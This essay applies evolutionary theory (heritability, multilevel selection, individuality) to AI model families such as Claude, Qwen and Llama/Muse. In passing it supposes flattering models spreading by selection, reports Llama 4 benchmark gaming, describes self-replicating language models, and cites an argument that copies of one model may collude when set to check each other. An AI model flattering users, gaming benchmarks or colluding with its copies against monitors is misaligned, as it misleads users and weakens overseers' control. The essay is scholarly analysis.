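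In a separate experiment, each recipe determined how much code labeled as having balanced or unbalanced brackets a model trained on. Selection for recognizing balanced code raised the trait's average from 0.46 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used the same kind of label as the training, so Dalla Riva also ran the version described earlier, in which the models saw brackets but no labels. Selection worked there too, which makes it less likely that the first result depended on the labels.

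Dalla Riva considers the theory's assumptions more plausible in small laboratory populations than in "commercial LLM markets", and does not claim that AI companies meet them. Deliberate engineering and borrowing between companies depart from the assumptions, but may only bring models to the same result sooner. The result does change when common models have strong advantages, when what people want from a model shifts rapidly, or when engineering changes the goal.

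Rapid shifts are a serious problem for a succession such as Claude. Fable 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 10 weeks later. Dalla Riva's recipes evolved for 25 generations under an unchanging test. At 10 weeks per release, 25 generations would take almost five years, and customers' demands are unlikely to stay the same that long.

### Do AI systems lack heritable variation?

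Kruijssen's *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that "heritable variation is not naturally present in modern AI systems". Many systems consist of one large model, which cannot produce variation by itself. Even when there are several, training them all to reduce the same error on the same data makes them converge. Kruijssen allows some exceptions, such as methods that combine the weights of different models.

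The proposed remedy is to keep a swarm of models and repeatedly make small random changes to their coefficients. As these mutations accumulate, they make the average model worse, but if conditions change unpredictably, one of the altered models may already suit the new conditions. Suppose the best value for some setting is 0 and will soon jump to either −1 or +1. A single model set to 0 will be off by 1 after the jump. In a swarm with settings of −1, 0 and +1, two of the three models are wrong before the jump, but one is exactly right after it. The system then gives more weight to whichever models have recently been accurate.

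Kruijssen proves that, under certain general conditions, this reduces the total error in changing environments. In tests on simple artificial prediction problems, the mutated swarm contained the best model after about 80% of the changes. The problems were linear, so the tests show little about whether random changes to a language model's weights would be useful.

The claim about variation is reasonable for a single training project but wrong for the Qwen tree. There, people create variation by training copies on different data for different purposes, and models derived from those copies inherit much of it. The disagreement with Dalla Riva is largely about whether the system includes the people who modify models. If it does, heritable variation is plentiful, but if it includes only the models, there may be none.

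Convergence could still lower V. If most people who build on Qwen tune their models for the same few tests, the derivatives may become more alike even as their number grows. Counting models would then overstate how much variation there is to select from.

### Models that copy their own genomes

The small networks in *Self-Replicating Language Models* produce variation without human editing, because errors in reciting their programs become mutations. Hintze set most of the conditions, so these populations are much easier to score as Darwinian populations than commercial ones.

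The first program had an extremely low C, because none of its 17 mutant offspring could reproduce. In one case, the name "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", so the surrounding system could not find the trained network. Hintze then designed a program with a smoother landscape, in which 48 lines of simple arithmetic determined settings such as the size of the network. Each setting was the sum of several lines, so breaking one line usually changed the setting a little without stopping the program.

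Competition was also part of the design. In the experiment in which 100 recipes competed for computation, each organism could use 40 trillion operations, first to train itself and then to produce offspring, which took one trillion operations each. A random draw from all the organisms' offspring filled the places in each generation.

| Recipe | Cost of training | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
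|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| After the first successful mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation reduced the number of offspring but spread because far more of those offspring could reproduce. The population's average number of exact copies per place rose from about 1 to 20 in 16 generations.

In an earlier trial, Hintze selected parents only for how few resources they used in training. In one generation, a mutant that hardly trained its network at all was chosen in 99 of the 100 parent draws. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Treating downloads of open models as fitness would be a similar mistake.

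Selection also simplified some of the replicators. One lineage, in which using fewer resources to copy was an advantage, reduced the resources needed per copy from 60 units to 0.0026, partly by losing its attention layer, which a network does not need to reproduce a fixed text. Another lineage carried 100 questions and answers that had no effect on its success. After 300 steps, 26 of those lines had mutated, and the network answered 84 of the questions correctly.

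S was high in the population experiment because the same rules applied to every organism. But in the first generation, a memory failure on the computing cluster destroyed the offspring of 39 organisms, regardless of their genomes.

Hintze's population therefore scores higher than Qwen's derivatives on S and α, and its first program scored much lower on C. Its H started very low and rose through selection, whereas computers have copied Qwen's weights exactly from the start. Both populations have plenty of variation, but Hintze's arose by accident, while people introduced most of Qwen's deliberately. Compared with the Claude succession, Hintze's population had many more members and a complete record of descent.

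Hintze describes, but did not test, the arrangement most like an open model family. A model would copy its weights and fine-tune the copy on a collection of text, which its offspring would also inherit and alter. Hintze would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what their parents had learned. Dalla Riva also calls engineers' deliberate improvements Lamarckian but thinks the theory of selection can still apply. Dalla Riva's view agrees better with Godfrey-Smith's measures, because none of them requires variation to be accidental.

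### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. Besides asking how capable a model is, regulators would ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They argue that current rules focus on factors such as intended use, capability and human oversight, and so do not identify the point at which an occasionally updated system becomes a population of lasting, modifiable agents. They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also have its model updated.

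An operator could already check most of the properties on their list by examining a single system. The operator could restart an agent to see whether changes to its memory survive, record the ways the agent can modify itself, and list the outside services it can reach. Researchers can also test whether a model can reproduce. Hintze gave models a description of the replication system and asked for a program that would replicate in it. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized open models. None of the 18 models Hintze ran locally in compressed form succeeded.

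Selection occurs among many systems, so inspecting one agent cannot reveal it. Researchers could already estimate several of Godfrey-Smith's measures for open models. They could estimate the fidelity of heredity (H) from the slope of offspring models' scores against their parents' scores. Few models have published scores, so researchers would have to test most of them themselves. They could estimate the amount of variation (V) by giving the same prompts to the models released each year and measuring how much the answers differ. A steady decline in these differences would support Kruijssen's claim that optimization makes models converge.

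Duplicate uploads offer a way to estimate S. When two people upload the same weights under different names, any difference in the copies' success must come from their circumstances, as with the twins in the lightning example. The more strongly the copies' numbers of derivatives correlate across many such pairs, the more the models' own traits determine success, rather than reputation, timing and luck. The estimate would probably be too low, because two copies of one model compete with each other.

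Researchers could estimate α from new releases. Suppose a new base model attracts 100 derivatives in a month, and similar models together get 80 fewer than expected from their earlier trend. The new model would then have taken about 80% of its derivatives from them. The models that lost derivatives would also be the best candidates to belong to the new model's population, whichever company made them.

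C is harder to measure. Researchers could check whether base models with nearly equal test scores also have nearly equal numbers of derivatives. But a large gap in derivatives between two similar models could result from either a rugged fitness landscape or luck, so they would first need a good estimate of S.

Outsiders cannot begin to estimate H for Claude until Anthropic discloses which releases started from which weights. Disclosure would establish descent, but it would not provide enough data to estimate heritability reliably. For example, if five pairs of parent and offspring models showed a correlation of 0.8 in some trait, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.99.

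## Selection between whole families

Claude has had too few releases to show much about selection within the family, but the family as a whole also competes with GPT, Gemini, Qwen and others. Selection could act on these families as well as on the models in them. Biologists call this multilevel selection, and they measure a group's success in two ways.

In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group succeeds by producing many members. Biologists use this measure to study how belonging to a group affects individuals and which individual traits spread as a result. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group succeeds by founding new groups and fails by dying out. Qwen would do well in MLS1 if people made many Qwen derivatives, and in MLS2 if it gave rise to other families.

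### A trait that rises in both families but falls overall

Suppose two open families, A and B, have 100 models each. Twenty of A's models and 80 of B's flatter their users. Within each family, people build more derivatives on the flattering models than on the others. But so many of B's models flatter that the family has a bad reputation, and people build fewer derivatives on all its models, flattering or not.

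| Models | Number | Derivatives of each | Total derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, flattering | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| A, plain | 80 | 3 | 240 |
| B, flattering | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| B, plain | 20 | 1 | 20 |

If every derivative behaves like its parent and the derivatives replace the parents, the share of flattering models rises from 20% to 25% in A and from 80% to 89% in B. Yet the share across both families falls from 50% to 48%, because A produced 320 of the 500 derivatives.

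Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, divides the covariance in the Price equation into a part between groups and a part within them:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(Cov<sub>within</sub>(*w*, *z*)).

Here *W* is a family's average relative fitness and *Z* is its share of flattering models. The average model has 2.5 derivatives, so *W* is 3.2/2.5, or 1.28, for A and 0.72 for B. The part between families is (1.28 × 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.8)/2 − 0.5, which is −0.084. Adding the part within families, +0.064, gives −0.02, the overall fall of two percentage points.

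The result depends on A being able to outgrow B. Under soft selection, each group fills a fixed number of places. If A and B each had 250 derivatives, the part between families would be zero, and the overall share of flattering models would rise to 57%.

Even without such a limit, the fall is temporary. If the numbers of derivatives per model stay the same, the share of models that flatter drops to 46% after two rounds, then climbs back to 54% after five and 82% after ten. By the fifth round, B has only 6% of the models, so selection between families has little variation to act on, while flattery keeps spreading within A. Selection between families can hold back such a trait for long only if something keeps renewing the differences between them, such as new families that start with few flattering models.

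Wade's division can also mislead about the causes. Suppose instead that every plain model had three derivatives and every flattering one had two, whatever its family. A would still outproduce B, but only because more of its models are plain. The equation would still show a difference between families. Another method, contextual analysis, separately estimates the effects of a model's own trait and its family's average. In the original example, the estimated effect of flattering would be one more derivative, and that of belonging to B instead of A would be two fewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's conclusion that neither method separates the causes properly in every case, though contextual analysis may be better for most multilevel selection.

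Flattery could spread among families even though it became rarer among models. Suppose A gives rise to one new family and B to three, and each new family starts with its parent's original share of flattering models. That share averages 65% across the new families, compared with 50% across the old ones.

### Do families found families?

One model family would most clearly found another if a company took an open model, trained it further and began its own series of releases. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, came close to this in March 2026 with its coding model Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), after users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor had added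 continued pretraining and reinforcement learning to the Kimi foundation.

Composer 2 therefore inherited weights, but it is hard to tell how much of Kimi survived. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, put the base model's contribution at about a quarter. eWeek describes this as a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes it as a quarter of the pretraining. Either way, the figure measures the amount of training rather than how much of Kimi was retained. Cursor could have spent three times as much computation as Moonshot on improving the model's programming and still left most of its general knowledge in place.

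Cursor already had Composer 1.5 when it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, so it was bringing new weights into an existing line. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 on Cursor's own test, and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The next release, Composer 2.5, is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor could have gone back to Kimi's original weights or trained Composer 2 further.

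If a new company had used Kimi to make its first model, the case for calling this a founding would be much stronger. But the new model would still be a derivative of Kimi, and a model family as defined here includes its derivatives. So an open family could never found another through its weights, because everything built on them would count as growth of the original family. To study MLS2, researchers would have to count a derivative as the start of a new family once another developer begins a succession of models from it.

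Staff can also leave and start a new family. In 2021, former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic. Anthropic went on to release Claude, while OpenAI continued to develop GPT. The founders could bring their skills, working habits and ideas about what to try next, but not OpenAI's weights.

Reproduction requires heredity, so Claude would have to resemble GPT more than it resembles families with no such connection. The two have a similar basic architecture and similar post-training methods, but so do Gemini and Llama, whose developers could read the same papers. People often leave a company because they want to change something, so the new family may resemble the old one least in the traits its founders cared about most.

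Meta's change from Llama to Muse is a different kind of case, because one family name replaced another. Meta had released Llama models since early 2023. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and was "widely panned as a dud" (Fortune, 2026). VentureBeat adds that there were eventually admissions that benchmarks had been gamed. In summer 2025, Mark Zuckerberg set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and recruited Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to lead it.

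The division's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on April 8, 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it a clean break from Llama and quotes Meta's description of "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts". Unlike Llama, Muse Spark is proprietary, although Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models. By July, Meta had released version 1.1 and Muse models for images and video.

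Muse inherited a lot from Meta, including money, computers and a place in the Meta AI app, but it is much less clear what it inherited from Llama. Meta may have reused some data or code, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team from the ground up, so even routines may not have carried over well. Muse also replaced Llama, leaving the number of families unchanged, so the process resembles metamorphosis more than reproduction.

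Llama is not clearly extinct either. Its succession may have ended, but anyone who has the weights can still make derivatives. It could keep doing well in the MLS1 sense for years without another release from Meta.

### Where the founders come from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strength of group selection depends partly on where a new group's founders come from. Until 1978, models of group selection assumed that migrants from every group mixed in a common pool, from which new groups drew their founders at random. Unless the new groups are very small, they start out nearly alike, so selection between them has little effect. Later models let each new group take all its founders from one old group. This preserves much more of the difference between groups and lets group selection work under a wider range of conditions.

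In the example of A and B, a large family founded from a random mixture of the 500 derivatives would start with about 48% flattering models. A family founded only from A's derivatives would start with about 25%, and one founded only from B's with about 89%.

A line that begins with Kimi's weights comes from a single source. A new company that hires from several competitors, trains on the public web and uses published methods draws on something much more like a common pool. Most ways of founding a leading developer are probably closer to the second case, which makes new families more alike and weakens selection between them.

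### Success by lasting

A family might succeed without founding others. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposed in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008) that biologists could assess fitness by how well lineages persist. One of his examples, described by Papale, is the quaking aspen, whose connected groves can cover more than 100 acres and survive for thousands of years while crowding out other species. On this view, such a grove is an evolutionary success even if it never produces another grove.

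Bouchard later applied the idea to communities, such as termites and the fungus that lives with them. In *Survival of the Systems*, Lenton, Kohler and colleagues extend it to social systems and look for properties, especially feedback cycles, that help a whole system last. If an AI family's models earn money and the developer uses it to train better models that earn more, this feedback cycle could keep the family going even though no single model lasts long.

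The main objection is that persistence alone can't build complex adaptations. Suppose there are 12 families, and six come from developers who test models carefully. Each year, 10% of the careful developers' families and 30% of the others end, and nobody starts new ones. After five years, about 3.5 of the careful developers' families and one of the others remain, on average. The careful developers' share has risen from 50% to 78%, so selection has changed which families are common. But fewer than five families are left, and none has gained a new trait from the process.

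Papale makes this objection to Bouchard using Godfrey-Smith's distinction between explaining how traits are distributed and explaining how they originated. Each improvement in an adaptation like the eye has to arise in a descendant of something that has the earlier ones. Reproduction makes this more likely by multiplying the individuals that have the earlier improvements, whereas a population that only shrinks will probably disappear before the later ones arise.

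One reply is that a lasting individual can change. This applies better to model families than to most organisms, because a developer can add an improvement with every release. Claude could accumulate many improvements this way without founding any new families. But those improvements would come from engineering or from selection among candidate models, and selection between families would only determine which of the resulting families lasted.

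Papale's own solution is to look for inheritance in the population as a whole. A population has memory if the effects of selection carry over to its later states, and regeneration if something replaces the members it loses. Neither requires each new member to have identifiable parents. For instance, animals whose microbes serve them well might release more of those microbes into their surroundings, where new animals pick up a mixture. Similarly, if most surviving AI companies tested their models carefully, new companies might imitate them, even if none had a particular parent company.

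Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, examine the biological cases offered for this view, including prions and animals with their microbes. They conclude that none shows complex adaptations evolving without lines of parents and offspring. They leave open whether culture is different, so their argument doesn't rule out evolution through imitation among companies. However, if newcomers copy the average survivor, an unusual improvement in one family will have little influence on them.

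### The song and the singers

In *It's the song, not the singer* (2016), the biologist W. Ford Doolittle and the philosopher Austin Booth go further and propose that selection acts on a pattern of interactions, the song, rather than on the microbes that carry it out, the singers. Many of an animal's microbes come from its surroundings rather than its parents, so animals of one species can have different microbes that do much the same chemical work. Suitable microbes reconstruct the pattern whenever conditions allow, and patterns that are reconstructed more readily persist and spread more than others.

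If Claude's characteristic manner comes from the constitution and so persists when the weights are replaced, the manner could be a song in this sense and each new set of weights a singer. This account describes continuity across successive models better than one based on copied weights.

Papale objects that appealing to processes only shifts the problem, because the evolution of the parts may explain the whole process without selection at the higher level. The same doubt applies to Claude. If Anthropic's staff like Claude's manner and restore it each time, their decisions explain why it lasts.

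Selection on a song adds something only if the song affects which singers exist. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* calls this effect recruitment. The nitrogen cycle, for example, supports the organisms that keep it going, and new variants of those organisms arise that would not have existed without it. The paper also notes that this is hard to test because nobody can rerun the Earth's history with a different cycle.

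Recruitment would be easier to look for in AI. If people came to expect Claude's manner from every assistant, other developers might train it into their own models. Researchers could ask those developers why they made the change, and check whether models that adopted the manner stayed in use longer. If they did, the manner would be spreading by recruitment, but into families that compete with Claude, so its spread would not count as success for the Claude family.

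### Families compared with species

Paleontologists have debated a similar question about species, which also last much longer than their members and sometimes give rise to new species. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, defend species selection against the objection that species have few adaptations of their own. They argue that adaptations are only one possible result of selection. Selection can act on a species through any trait that affects the species' own chances of surviving or splitting, even if the trait is a by-product of evolution at a lower level.

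Their main example is variability. Variability is just a summary of how a species' organisms differ, and it need not have evolved for the species' benefit. Yet a varied species may survive a change that destroys a uniform one. Qwen's derivatives could help their family in the same way. People made them for thousands of separate purposes, but if demand suddenly shifted from large models to ones that run on phones, a family that already had many small derivatives would have an advantage.

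Gould and Lloyd also require a unit of selection to have a distinct beginning and end, and enough stability in between. Sexual species meet this standard because their members breed only with one another. Local populations within a species are weaker candidates, since outsiders can move in and change them. Model families are more like local populations, because developers can merge models from different families or train one family's models on another's outputs.

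Stability is a bigger problem. The geneticist Ronald Fisher accepted that selection among species exists but thought it must be weak, because species are few and last far longer than organisms. Gould and Lloyd answer that species selection can still be powerful, especially if punctuated equilibrium holds. In that theory, most species change little between their origin and extinction, so changes within species don't outweigh the differences between them.

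Model families have no such calm periods. About three years passed between the first Llama and the first Muse. At one release every ten weeks, as for Fable 5.2, a family could have about 15 releases in that time. If a trait became one percentage point more common with each release, selection between families would have to reduce it by about 15 points every three years to keep it level.

As with Claude's releases, the small number of families makes it hard to tell selection from luck. Suppose there are ten leading families, five have a certain trait, and four of the ten found new families. Even if the trait makes no difference, at least three of the four founders will have it about 26% of the time.

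Fisher's argument therefore applies more strongly to model families than to species. Families differ in how long they last, so some selection by persistence is likely. But few families clearly give rise to others, those that do may pass on little that is distinctive, and change within a family is fast enough to overwhelm the effects of selection between families. At present, such selection can only be weak. It could become stronger if open models regularly gave rise to new families that kept most of the original weights, and if those families gave rise to others in turn.

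The loss of a family would matter even if selection between families were weak. Gould and Lloyd point out that when a species dies out, all its organisms and genes go with it, whatever their individual merits. Similarly, if Anthropic went bankrupt and nobody took over its weights, every Claude model would go out of use, including any that were better than their competitors. Because there are so few families, one such accident could change the mix of AI models more than years of selection.

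## Whether a model family is an evolutionary individual

Something can work as a single thing without being an evolutionary individual. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* distinguishes an organism, whose parts work together to keep it going, from an individual, which can take part in natural selection as a whole. A mule is an organism but not an individual in this sense, because it can't reproduce. Similarly, if one bankruptcy could end every Claude model, the family might seem to be a single thing with the models as its parts, but that alone would not make it an evolutionary individual.

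Even within evolutionary theory, "individual" has several senses:

- For Godfrey-Smith, an individual is a member of a Darwinian population, such as a bacterium in a flask.
- For Hull, an individual is a historical entity with one continuous history, which begins and ends at particular times and places. Hull argued in the 1970s that species are individuals in this sense. On this view, animals exactly like tigers that evolved on another planet would not be tigers.
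- For the biologist Richard Michod, a group becomes an individual as its parts lose their own fitness to the whole. In the alga *Volvox carteri*, most cells swim but never reproduce, while a few reproduce but can't swim.
- For the philosopher Ellen Clarke, an individual has mechanisms that limit selection among its parts and mechanisms that allow selection between wholes. Honeybee workers, for example, eat eggs that other workers lay.
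- For David Krakauer and colleagues, an individual is a system that carries information about itself forward in time, so that its present state helps to predict its future.

A human being is an individual in all five senses. A model family may be one in some senses and not in others.

### Aphids, dandelions and Pando

In spring, an aphid hatches from a fertilized egg and gives birth to daughters without mating. The daughters do the same, and by late summer one egg may have produced an enormous number of aphids. In autumn, males and females appear, mate and produce the next year's eggs. Janzen counted all the aphids from one egg as a single evolutionary individual. On this view, the summer births are growth of that individual, and only the fertilized eggs are its offspring.

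Janzen's view of dandelions as one scattered individual follows the same reasoning. He thought that having scattered parts, rather than parts held together like a tree's, suited the resources dandelions depend on.

Godfrey-Smith makes this sound less strange by approaching it in small steps. Botanists call each separate-looking plant a ramet, and everything that grew from one fertilization a genet. An oak's branches join above the ground, while the trunks of an aspen grove join below it, and this difference shouldn't affect how we count them. Violets also grow new plants from old ones, but the connecting runners are thin and break easily. If the aspen grove is one individual, the violets seem to be one too, even after the runners have broken. By the same reasoning, all the Red Delicious apple trees in the world are parts of one tree that once lived in Iowa.

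Pando, an aspen grove in Utah, has around 47,000 trunks that share one root system and the same genes. Each trunk is still an individual in a sense, because cutting it down leaves the others standing. In *The Pando Problem*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit uses the grove to argue that individuality in AI is often more like that of plants than that of humans.

Kulveit lists three things a person talking to an AI might be talking to: a single conversation, everything that runs on the same weights, or the model family. The second is most like Pando. A provider can stop one running copy of Fable 5.2 without affecting the others, and all the copies come from the same stored weights, which roughly correspond to Pando's roots.

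The copies are also more alike than Pando's trunks, which slowly diverge through mutation. Godfrey-Smith estimates that human cells gain about 1.8 point mutations per division, so two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago differ by about 144. Running copies of a model gain no mutations, which strengthens the case for counting them as one scattered individual.

Kulveit is mainly interested in how copies might cooperate. Many safety schemes set AI models against one another, for instance by having one check another's work, which assumes that the models are separate agents. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to make them really fight, because one brain controls both. Two copies of Fable 5.2 may be similarly poor opponents, even though they run on different machines.

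### Why a succession is less like Pando

Kulveit thinks it may be natural to treat a model family as one individual if developers keep updating a model while its character and name stay fairly consistent. But Pando's trunks have nearly the same genes, whereas successive releases have different weights. The 144 mutations in Godfrey-Smith's example amount to roughly one change per 40 million DNA bases. In Ritch's comparison, long further pretraining moved a model's weights almost as far from the original as an unrelated model's weights are.

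Even if Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by training Fable 5.1 further, the two might be less closely related than two trunks of one grove. If Anthropic instead trained Fable 5.2 from random weights, the succession would be more like a forester clearing a grove and replanting it with seedlings that look like the old trees.

A persistent character might instead unify the family, but then a competitor's successful imitation of Claude's character would also be part of Claude. Kulveit points out that character and weights can vary independently. The same weights could support both the polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky character, and a developer with enough data could probably reproduce Claude's character in a different model.

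*The Artificial Self* observes that AI systems can identify as personas or as model families, and so need not treat the replacement of their weights as death. How a model identifies could greatly affect its behavior, but it doesn't settle whether the family is an evolutionary individual, because training can change how a model describes itself without changing its ancestry.

### Shared history and shared fate

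The Claude family easily meets Hull's standard. It began with particular releases in 2023, has continued within one company, and could end. A competitor's model would not belong to the family even if the competitor adopted Claude's constitution word for word. Qwen's boundaries are less clear, because a model made by merging a Qwen model with one from another family descends from both.

But Hull's standard is loose enough to include a newspaper or a football club. Hull also distinguished interactors from lineages, which change as a result of selection. A species can therefore be a historical individual even if selection acts only on the organisms in it. The same could be true of Claude and its models.

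Michod's standard is much harder to meet. Suppose that a cell's fitness is its ability to survive, *v*, multiplied by its ability to reproduce, *b*, and that a group's fitness is the average *v* multiplied by the average *b*. Two all-round cells with 0.5 for each ability have a fitness of 0.25, and so does the pair. If one cell now specializes completely in survival (*v* = 1, *b* = 0) and the other in reproduction (*v* = 0, *b* = 1), each has a fitness of zero. The pair's fitness is still 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In general,

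average of *vb* = (average *v*)(average *b*) + Cov(*v*, *b*).

The covariance here is −0.25, which accounts for the whole difference between the fitness of the cells and that of the pair.

Anthropic's models may divide their work in a slightly similar way. Fable 5 earns money from the public, while Mythos Preview had few users but may have been the base for later models. Fable 5 also depends on Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when a classifier detects a risky topic. But this division of labor comes from the company's decisions, and none of the models has lost the ability to do without the others, whereas a swimming cell in *Volvox* can't found a new colony. Anthropic could train any of the models further, and it could have Fable 5 refuse risky questions instead of passing them on.

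A weaker standard is whether the models share a fate. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* distinguishes two kinds of common interest, both of which require the parts' fitness to be linked. The common interest is contingent if the parts can withdraw from the system, at least at some stages, and necessary if they can't.

Qwen's derivatives can withdraw, because people could go on copying and modifying them if Alibaba closed. Claude models can't withdraw unless someone steals or publishes their weights, so their common interest looks closer to the necessary kind. But their fortunes are only partly linked, because what is good for one model is often bad for another. Revenue from Fable 5.1 may help pay for Fable 5.2, but 5.1 is used less as customers move to 5.2, and Anthropic will eventually retire 5.1.

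### Policing from inside or outside

Clarke's sense requires something that limits selection among the members of the family. Keeping the weights private does this for Claude's running copies.

When Anthropic tests several candidate models and builds on the best, it carries out selection among releases and candidates rather than suppressing it. But its control prevents some selection by other people. If customers loved an old Claude model that Anthropic considered unsafe, they could not keep it in use or develop new versions of it.

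A developer also differs from a honeybee worker, which is part of the colony it polices. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how outside control can make a group evolve as a unit. In one example, bacteria grow into mats on separate reeds in a pond. When a mat dies, cells from another mat can colonize the empty reed. The mats therefore have parents and offspring, although the cells have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding.

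Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded all but the 30 communities closest to yellow and used two samples from each of those to start new ones. The green cells grew faster, and they took over every community within 35 rounds when the researchers picked communities at random, but mixed communities survived when the researchers selected for yellow.

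The researchers' choices held back selection among the cells, so this was policing from outside. Rainey expects continued selection to favor cells that help keep the mixture balanced, for example by sticking together. Suppose only one in ten new communities resembles its parent, and a mutation raises this to one in two. Communities with the mutation would soon replace the others, and the researchers' help would gradually become unnecessary.

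Anthropic's control of Claude resembles the start of this experiment more than its expected end. If someone published Claude's weights, nothing in them would stop people from developing the models in incompatible directions, as people already do with Qwen. Some control would shift to the family itself if Claude models graded possible successors and rejected those that departed from Claude's usual behavior. But Anthropic's staff would still choose the grader and could overrule it.

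One could also count the staff as part of the individual, as developmental systems theorists might. The policing would then be internal, but the individual would be Anthropic together with its models. That combination is a better candidate for an individual in Clarke's sense than the model family alone.

### Information carried forward

The same problem of boundaries arises for Krakauer and colleagues' account. Let *S* be the present state of a system, *S*′ its next state, and *E* the state of its environment. Two of their measures are

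*I*(*S*′; *S*) and *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*).

The first is the information that the present state gives about the next one. The second is the information that the present state adds when the state of the environment is already known.

Suppose a family's manner is equally likely to be formal or casual, and every release keeps the manner of the last. The first measure is then one bit. If a written specification sets the manner each time and counts as part of the environment, the second measure is zero, because anyone who has read the specification learns nothing more from the previous release. The second measure is above zero if a habit passes from one release to the next through the weights and the specification doesn't mention it.

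If a family's releases resemble one another only because of a shared document, the family carries information forward only in combination with that document. Anthropic discloses neither the starting weights nor most of the training data for Claude releases, so outsiders can measure how similar the releases are but can't tell how much of that similarity comes from the models and how much from their surroundings.

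### Persistence without descent

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) is about how new kinds of individual arise, and it directly addresses today's language models. In most known cases, things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Sometimes they were relatives, as when single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms, and sometimes they were unrelated, as when two microbes merged to form the ancestor of our own cells.

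Rainey proposes that a lineage could also undergo an autogenic transition, in which it produces a new component and later incorporates it into a new individual. Most things a lineage produces, such as tools and language, influence its evolution without becoming part of a new individual. A few become separate populations, such as a contagious dog cancer that began as the cells of a single dog and now spreads between dogs as its own lineage.

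Rainey considers three routes by which humans and AI could form an individual:

1. AI systems don't reproduce, but they last and change the conditions under which humans evolve.
2. AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with humans.
3. AI passes from human parents to their children, so that each human and AI pair has parents and offspring.

Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit the first route. Developers retrain and update them, and each version keeps improvements from the last, but the systems do not reproduce independently. Rainey compares this "persistence without descent" to Lamarckian inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* also uses "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later models inherit, and reserves "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants.

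Rainey concludes that such systems remain "largely outside the domain of full Darwinian individuality" because humans and AI do not reproduce together as a unit. Rainey's earlier draft of *Autogenic transitions in individuality* placed them outside it without qualification. Both versions allow a borderline case, in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Humans would still do the reproducing, but their success would depend on a lasting AI partner.

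In the draft, Rainey objects to relying on persistence, arguing much as Papale does that only reproduction lets selection build up improvements to the whole unit.

"Persistence without descent" describes Claude well as a service, since the name, the company and many of the customers stay the same while the models improve, but it describes the weights less clearly. If Anthropic keeps training the same weights, they persist and acquire improvements. If it trains a successor from scratch, the old weights acquire nothing, and the improvements survive in the company's data, code and staff. In that case, the comparison with Lamarck applies to Anthropic's development process, not to any model.

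### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg had already presented a more ambitious idea in a 2025 opinion piece in PNAS. They imagine an AI system that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function", in a passage reproduced in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They also suggest that AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

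On this proposal, selection would act on humans and AI together. According to *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the center for information. Rainey and Hochberg regard AI's influence on education, careers and the choice of partners as an early sign. They compare the possible result to the merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns in the 2026 article that humans could become the mitochondria, even though they created AI.

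At present, humans and AI seem closer to another partnership that Godfrey-Smith describes. Some small fish called gobies share burrows with shrimp. The fish and the shrimp reproduce separately, so it would be a stretch to say that the pair reproduces.

Rainey's third route describes the change that would be needed. In its simplest version, society gives each child an AI system copied from those of the parents. If some combinations of human and AI led to more children, and those children inherited both parts, selection could act on the combination. A beaver's dam may also outlast its builder, but Rainey classes it as part of the environment, not part of the system that links parents to offspring.

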